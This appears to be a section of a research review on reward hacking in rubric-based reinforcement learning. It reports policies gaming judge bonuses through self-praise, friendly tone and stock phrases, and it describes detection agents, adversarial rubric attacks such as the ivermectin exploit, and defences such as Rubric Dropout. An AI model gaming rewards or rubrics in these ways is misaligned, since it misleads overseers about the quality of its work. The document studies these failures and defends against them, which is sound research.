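In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaw a policy will exploit or when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this uncertainty in June by adding a known flaw to the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the response against the rubric, and the other gives a bonus if the response has a chosen feature:

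$$\text{training reward}=\text{rubric score}+0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. A response with a rubric score of 0.4 and the feature earns 0.9, while a better response that scores 0.6 but lacks the feature earns only 0.6. Because CHERRL records the rubric score and the bonus separately, researchers can see when the policy starts to sacrifice quality for bonuses.

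The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Wang and colleagues tested four features: certain words or phrases, a friendly closing tone, praise for the response itself, and a rigid three-part format. They tested each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs.

The start of gaming was defined as the first step at which the training reward exceeded the rubric score by a set amount on average and a minimum share of top-scoring responses showed the feature. An average difference of 0.10, for example, means that about 20% of responses received the bonus. The calculation was repeated with 12 pairs of thresholds, and the most common result was taken as the start.

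Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how often successful and unsuccessful responses had the feature during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

| Feature | Tasks | Start of gaming (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
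| Certain phrases | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a flaw sooner when the feature tends to accompany good work, because training for quality then makes the feature more common too. The self-praise runs fit this well, but there are only six. The features may also differ in how often the untrained policy produces them. The team suggests that tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench led to no gaming because they were rare. A test that varied the odds ratio and the starting frequency separately would show which matters more.

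Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly. The share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The policy probably exploited the format more slowly because the format was harder for it to produce.

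Gaming also made the policies worse at their tasks. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4. The policy scored 44.4 with a bonus for phrases and 43.2 with a bonus for tone, so it lost most of the benefit of training in both cases. With a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, well below the untrained policy.

CHERRL reproduces only verifier failure. It tracks quality with the other judge's rubric score, so any flaw in the rubric affects that record too. Its bonus of 0.5 for one easily recognised feature is also a much larger and simpler flaw than the mistakes in the Scale AI runs, which were spread over thousands of criteria. The point at which gaming starts in CHERRL may therefore be a poor guide to how soon it starts in ordinary training.

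The known starting steps are more useful for testing ways to detect gaming. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early and late responses, and searches for the step where a suspicious pattern begins. The agent has access to the total reward but not its two parts. It detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average, at a cost of about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that checked fixed steps one at a time missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

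The published comparison covers only runs in which gaming occurred. Running the agent on the two runs without gaming, and on policies trained without a bonus, would show how often it raises false alarms.

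## Making rubrics harder to game

A developer can repair a rubric before training starts or change the reward while the policy is learning. Repairs before training mostly address rubric-design failure by adding missing criteria or making vague ones precise. Changes during training can also respond to what the policy has learned to exploit. Either approach can be combined with a stronger verifier, which greatly reduced verifier failure in the Scale AI experiments.

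### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Rubricon improves its drafts with deliberately bad responses. RubricArmor, which Yang and colleagues introduced in *Rubric Armor*, sets a harder test, because the bad response must earn full reward. A language model writes a first rubric from the prompt, and the method then repeats five steps:

1. An attacker reads the rubric, writes a complete response with a serious defect, and describes the defect.
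2. The verifier grades the response. The attack continues only if the response meets every criterion.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the defect is present and whether it does serious harm.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
5. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the same response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the new wording.

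The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full reward. The revised rubric fixes this design failure by also checking the location, so the response loses points. The method can also reduce verifier failure, because it runs the attacks against the same verifier that later supplies the training reward. If the verifier accepts a loose paraphrase, the repair agent can write the exact requirement into the criterion.

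The Paris example also shows the limits of repairing one defect at a time. The new criterion catches a wrong continent but probably not a wrong river or founding date, and seven rounds can't cover every false statement a response might contain.

The comparison that included the rerun of RRD used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in every role except verifier. RubricArmor averaged 77.09%, Chasing the Tail came second with 73.97%, and a direct prompt scored 70.11%. Longer rubrics can't explain much of the gain, since the average JudgeBench rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

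Yang and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the method. When the attacker only described possible defects and wrote no response, accuracy fell to 71.69%. When it wrote a response that met the rubric but did not try to make it bad, accuracy fell to 72.80%. Both versions also left out the quality judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the full method's lead comes from the attacks and how much from confirming each defect before acting on it.

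Extra computation may also explain part of the gain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran with low reasoning effort, and every round gave it another chance to work out the correct answer and write it into the rubric. This would help most on JudgeBench, where each question has a correct answer. RubricArmor raised accuracy there by 11.5 points with Gemini as the generator, but by only 0.9 points with GLM-5.1, which had reached 85.4% with a direct prompt. A fairer comparison would allow as many tokens for the direct prompt as for the full loop.

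A more basic weakness is that the same model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defect, repairs the rubric and reviews the repair. If that model has not learned that nobody should push a prolapsed umbilical cord back in, it is unlikely to include this error in an attack or detect it as a defect, and the rubric then remains without a criterion against it. The model can also wrongly flag a correct statement as a defect and write a criterion against it. The team acknowledges that the quality judge's errors can enter the rubric. They tried five generators but switched every role to the new model each time, so they did not test whether an attacker and a judge from different model families would find more defects.

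### Training on the repaired rubrics

The team then trained three policies (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on 2,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. Each policy received five scores, one on BiGGen Bench and two each on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard (with and without a correction for length or style). RubricArmor produced the best result on 13 of the 15 scores, and Chasing the Tail did so on the other two, both uncorrected win rates for the 7B policy.

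RubricArmor never led the best rival by more than 1.6 points, and the 15 results come from only three trained policies, so they are not independent. Its advantage over direct prompting was larger. On AlpacaEval with length correction, the 3B policy won 24.3% of comparisons when trained on RubricArmor's rubrics and 18.2% when trained on directly prompted ones. The gap was 3.4 points for the 7B policy and 0.7 for Qwen3-4B.

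Yang and colleagues call the corrected win rates indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces gaming. They are very indirect evidence because the runs were short. With 2,000 prompts, batches of 128 and three passes through the data, each policy received about 47 updates. In the CHERRL experiments, where researchers planted a bias in the judge, the earliest gaming began at step 68. Steps aren't directly comparable between studies, but serious gaming may not have had time to develop. Training with the directly prompted rubrics, which were expected to be vulnerable to gaming, also improved 14 of the 15 scores. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training with repaired rubrics produces somewhat better policies. Showing that repaired rubrics prevent gaming would require longer runs in which the unrepaired rubrics visibly fail.

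### Testing rubrics with impossible tasks

An outside attacker can test a rubric without sharing its writer's blind spots. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) collects 169 tasks that push a model toward a conclusion the supplied documents cannot support, and an honest response has to say that the support is missing. Each task has a certificate, hidden from the rubric generator, that lists the claims an honest response may and may not make.

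Claude Opus 5 reads the generated rubric and writes an attack, a response meant to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score the attack and a fixed honest response. Opus 5 then checks whether the attack violates the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if it does and the attack scores at least as high as the honest response.

One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, so they don't support any figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet offered 20 of its 100 points for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials exist. The attack response answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest response explained why nobody could derive a figure and scored 36.

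Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks. The attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because at least two of three reference generators had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. The attacker never exploited rubrics written to match the certificates on these tasks. This is reassuring but almost guaranteed, because the same certificates define what counts as a violation.

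The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores and changed only this model, the rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing generators under one fixed checker than for estimating how often rubrics fail, although a different checker might also change how the generators rank.

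The team also used the benchmark to test the effect of adding an instruction that the rubric should reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. On the hard tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. The instruction is worth including because it is so easy to add, but it leaves many rubrics open to attack. It may also make rubrics reward refusals too readily, which the team did not check.

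When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, the attacker exploited some but not others on 27 of the 45 tasks. This suggests that a developer could attack several draft rubrics and keep the one that is hardest to exploit, though the team did not try this.

*ImpossibleRubrics* would be a good test for RubricArmor because its attacker and checker are separate from the rubric generator. In the ivermectin rubric, for example, the generator's notes describe 0.0% as the only defensible answer. If the same model also acted as RubricArmor's quality judge, it might well find no defect in the attack and leave the rubric unchanged. However, the benchmark doesn't train a policy. It shows that an attacker who can read the rubric can exploit it, but a policy in training has to find the exploit by trial and error.

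### Fixed criteria against known tricks

A developer who knows how policies tend to cheat can add the same criteria to every rubric, as Moonshot did when it prohibited self-praise in Kimi K2. RIFL, a method for training models to follow instructions (He et al., 2026), also takes this approach. Yang and colleagues write in *Rubric Dropout* that RIFL appends a fixed set of negative criteria that penalise known failure modes. Such criteria can address both kinds of failure, since a ban on self-praise removes a trick that fools verifiers and a ban on padding covers something that most rubrics don't check.

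Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested a related approach as a baseline in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They added a fixed set of general requirements to human-written rubrics and used the result to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but its length-corrected win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 52.4% to 53.8%. We would expect this pattern if the requirements discouraged padding, though the changes are small.

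People who write fixed criteria can't anticipate a trick that nobody has seen, and general wording may not be enough even for a familiar one. For example, the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to their medical rubrics barely helped.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Online Rubrics Elicitation, the main method that Rezaei and colleagues propose, adds new criteria throughout training. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight responses and a control policy writes another eight. The control is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in eight pairs and turns differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. After duplicates are merged, about eight criteria are added to the rubric before the rewards are calculated.

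In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses earn full reward, but one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds a correct but unnecessary remark about solubility. Comparing them could produce a criterion that rewards the useful addition or discourages the unnecessary one.

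The team supports the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. Let $g_U$ be the average direction in which a complete rubric would change the policy's parameters $\theta$, and $g_R$ the direction that the current rubric gives. Then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert_2^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total size of the weights of the missing criteria, and the square root measures how strongly the probabilities of responses react to a change in the parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10 and the method recovers criteria worth 4, the bound falls by 40%. The argument assumes that each new criterion belongs in the complete rubric and has the right weight. A mistaken criterion would add an error of its own.

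The next table shows win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 1,500 general prompts. GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier, and all the trained versions except the one in the second row started from human-written rubrics.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Rubrics written by o3-mini | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
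| Human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, control is the model before training | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, control is the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after correcting for length. The policy had apparently learned mostly to write longer answers. Online elicitation raised the length-corrected win rate by 2 to 3 points, a modest gain that suggests a real improvement. Comparing pairs of responses also worked better than reading one response at a time.

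The method mainly addresses rubric-design failure. It can also reduce verifier failure when o3-mini detects a trick and writes a criterion against it. o3-mini is prompted to write criteria that separate helpful responses from those gaming the system. One new criterion, for example, required a response to avoid over-specification and over-enumeration, which long checklists encourage. But GPT-4.1-mini also grades the new criteria, so a policy can exploit its leniency there too.

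The instructions also forbid o3-mini from adding criteria based on its own knowledge, so if no response mentions the umbilical cord, the method will not add a criterion about it. o3-mini also has no labels showing which of two responses is better, so it can reward the wrong difference. The experiment did not apply online elicitation to generated rubrics, although those probably have more gaps to fill.

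DR Tulu, a research agent, also uses rubrics that change during training. Shan and Shao classify both its general and its prompt-specific criteria as evolving, and list GRPO as its training algorithm. They warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift. Mei and colleagues saw something similar with a policy that wrote its own rubrics. Its reward rose while its test scores collapsed. Online elicitation has some protection against this because o3-mini stays fixed and the human criteria remain in the rubric.

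### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a new random selection of its criteria at each training step. Yang and colleagues, the Scale AI team whose two-judge experiments showed gaming in Qwen3-8B, proposed it in August 2026. The method drops a set fraction of the criteria, such as 30% or 50%, before calculating the reward, but always keeps at least three. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

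The idea is that a trick which works on one criterion no longer pays off every time. Let $u$ be a response's lead over its group's average, in weighted points before any scaling. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=(1-f)\,u_{\text{full}},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2,$$

where $u_{\text{full}}$ is the lead under the full rubric and $\delta_k$ is the response's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict.

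Suppose response A leads by 4 points because of a single criterion, while response B leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. Randomly dropping half the criteria leaves both with an average lead of 2 points. But A's lead is either 0 or 4, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for B. The model should therefore learn A's behaviour more slowly, because the training signal for it is noisier.

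The argument has an obvious weakness, because noise can affect valuable knowledge just as it affects a trick. Correct first aid for the cord may also depend on a single criterion, while padding can earn points on many. Yang and colleagues present the calculation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They tested dropout in the same two-judge set-up, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the better measure of quality, and added two smaller Qwen3 policies. The table shows the average score Claude gave over steps 400 to 600, after gaming had begun.

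| Policy | Test | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the average, but a repeated run makes the medical gains look uncertain. Two runs of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. That 3-point difference between identical set-ups is as large as any HealthBench gain in the table. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B policy on ResearchQA are more convincing, although dropout only reduced the decline there and didn't prevent it. Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when trained without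 dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped.

Dropout mainly addresses verifier failure, and only partly. For the 8B medical policy, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% with dropout, so most of the undeserved credit remained. If the verifier is lenient on nearly every criterion, the policy can still exploit the ones left after half are hidden. Dropout also can't fix a rubric-design failure caused by a missing criterion, because it only removes criteria.

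Repeated criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria state the same requirement, as often happens in RubricHub, independent 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore also tested block dropout, which groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together, removing the whole requirement about half the time. Claude's scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with block dropout than with independent dropout for all three model sizes in both fields. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, is based only on the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher, so it is unclear whether block dropout is better in that setting.

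Giving some criteria more weight did not work as a substitute. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most, scored 27.0 on HealthBench Hard with the 8B policy, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The team suggests that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to prefer reweighting.

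### Costs and tests without a rubric

| Repair | Main target | Extra cost | Tested by judges without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Rubric-design failure | Up to seven rounds per prompt, once | Yes |
| Fixed criteria | Known tricks of both kinds | Writing the criteria, and a few more checks per response | Yes, for general requirements |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | Rubric-design failure | Eight comparisons each time a prompt appears, plus more responses and checks | Yes |
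| Rubric Dropout | Verifier failure | No extra verifier calls | No |

Online elicitation needs 36,000 comparisons for 1,500 prompts and three passes through the data. It also adds about eight criteria to rubrics that average 10.4, which nearly doubles the verifier's work. In RubricArmor, a successful round takes four calls to the generator model and two gradings by the verifier. Seven such rounds for each of the same prompts would take about 42,000 calls plus the gradings, or more if some attacks need a second attempt, but in practice over half the prompts stop early. The two methods therefore need similar amounts of compute for one training run, but a developer can reuse RubricArmor's rubrics for the next policy, while online elicitation must be repeated. Dropout takes so little compute that a developer could reasonably add it to either method.

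The last column of the table needs some caution. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard judges compare whole responses without a rubric, so they can notice faults that no criterion covers. The Rubric Dropout tests instead have Claude apply the criteria that come with HealthBench and ResearchQA. Those criteria are new to the policy, but they can share the training rubrics' preference for complete answers over concise ones.

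Even the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results don't show that a repair works where gaming is worst. In the Scale AI medical experiments, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model to the trained policy. Nothing so severe happened in the RubricArmor and online elicitation experiments, where ordinary rubrics also left most scores the same or better. There is evidence from a severe case for Ryu and colleagues' per-sentence scoring, which reversed the judges' preference in an experiment similar to Scale AI's.

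The other repairs need the same test. Researchers could train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts for 450 steps with each repair, then ask judges without a rubric to compare each trained model with the original. Another run could apply RubricArmor before training and dropout during training, since the two target different failures.
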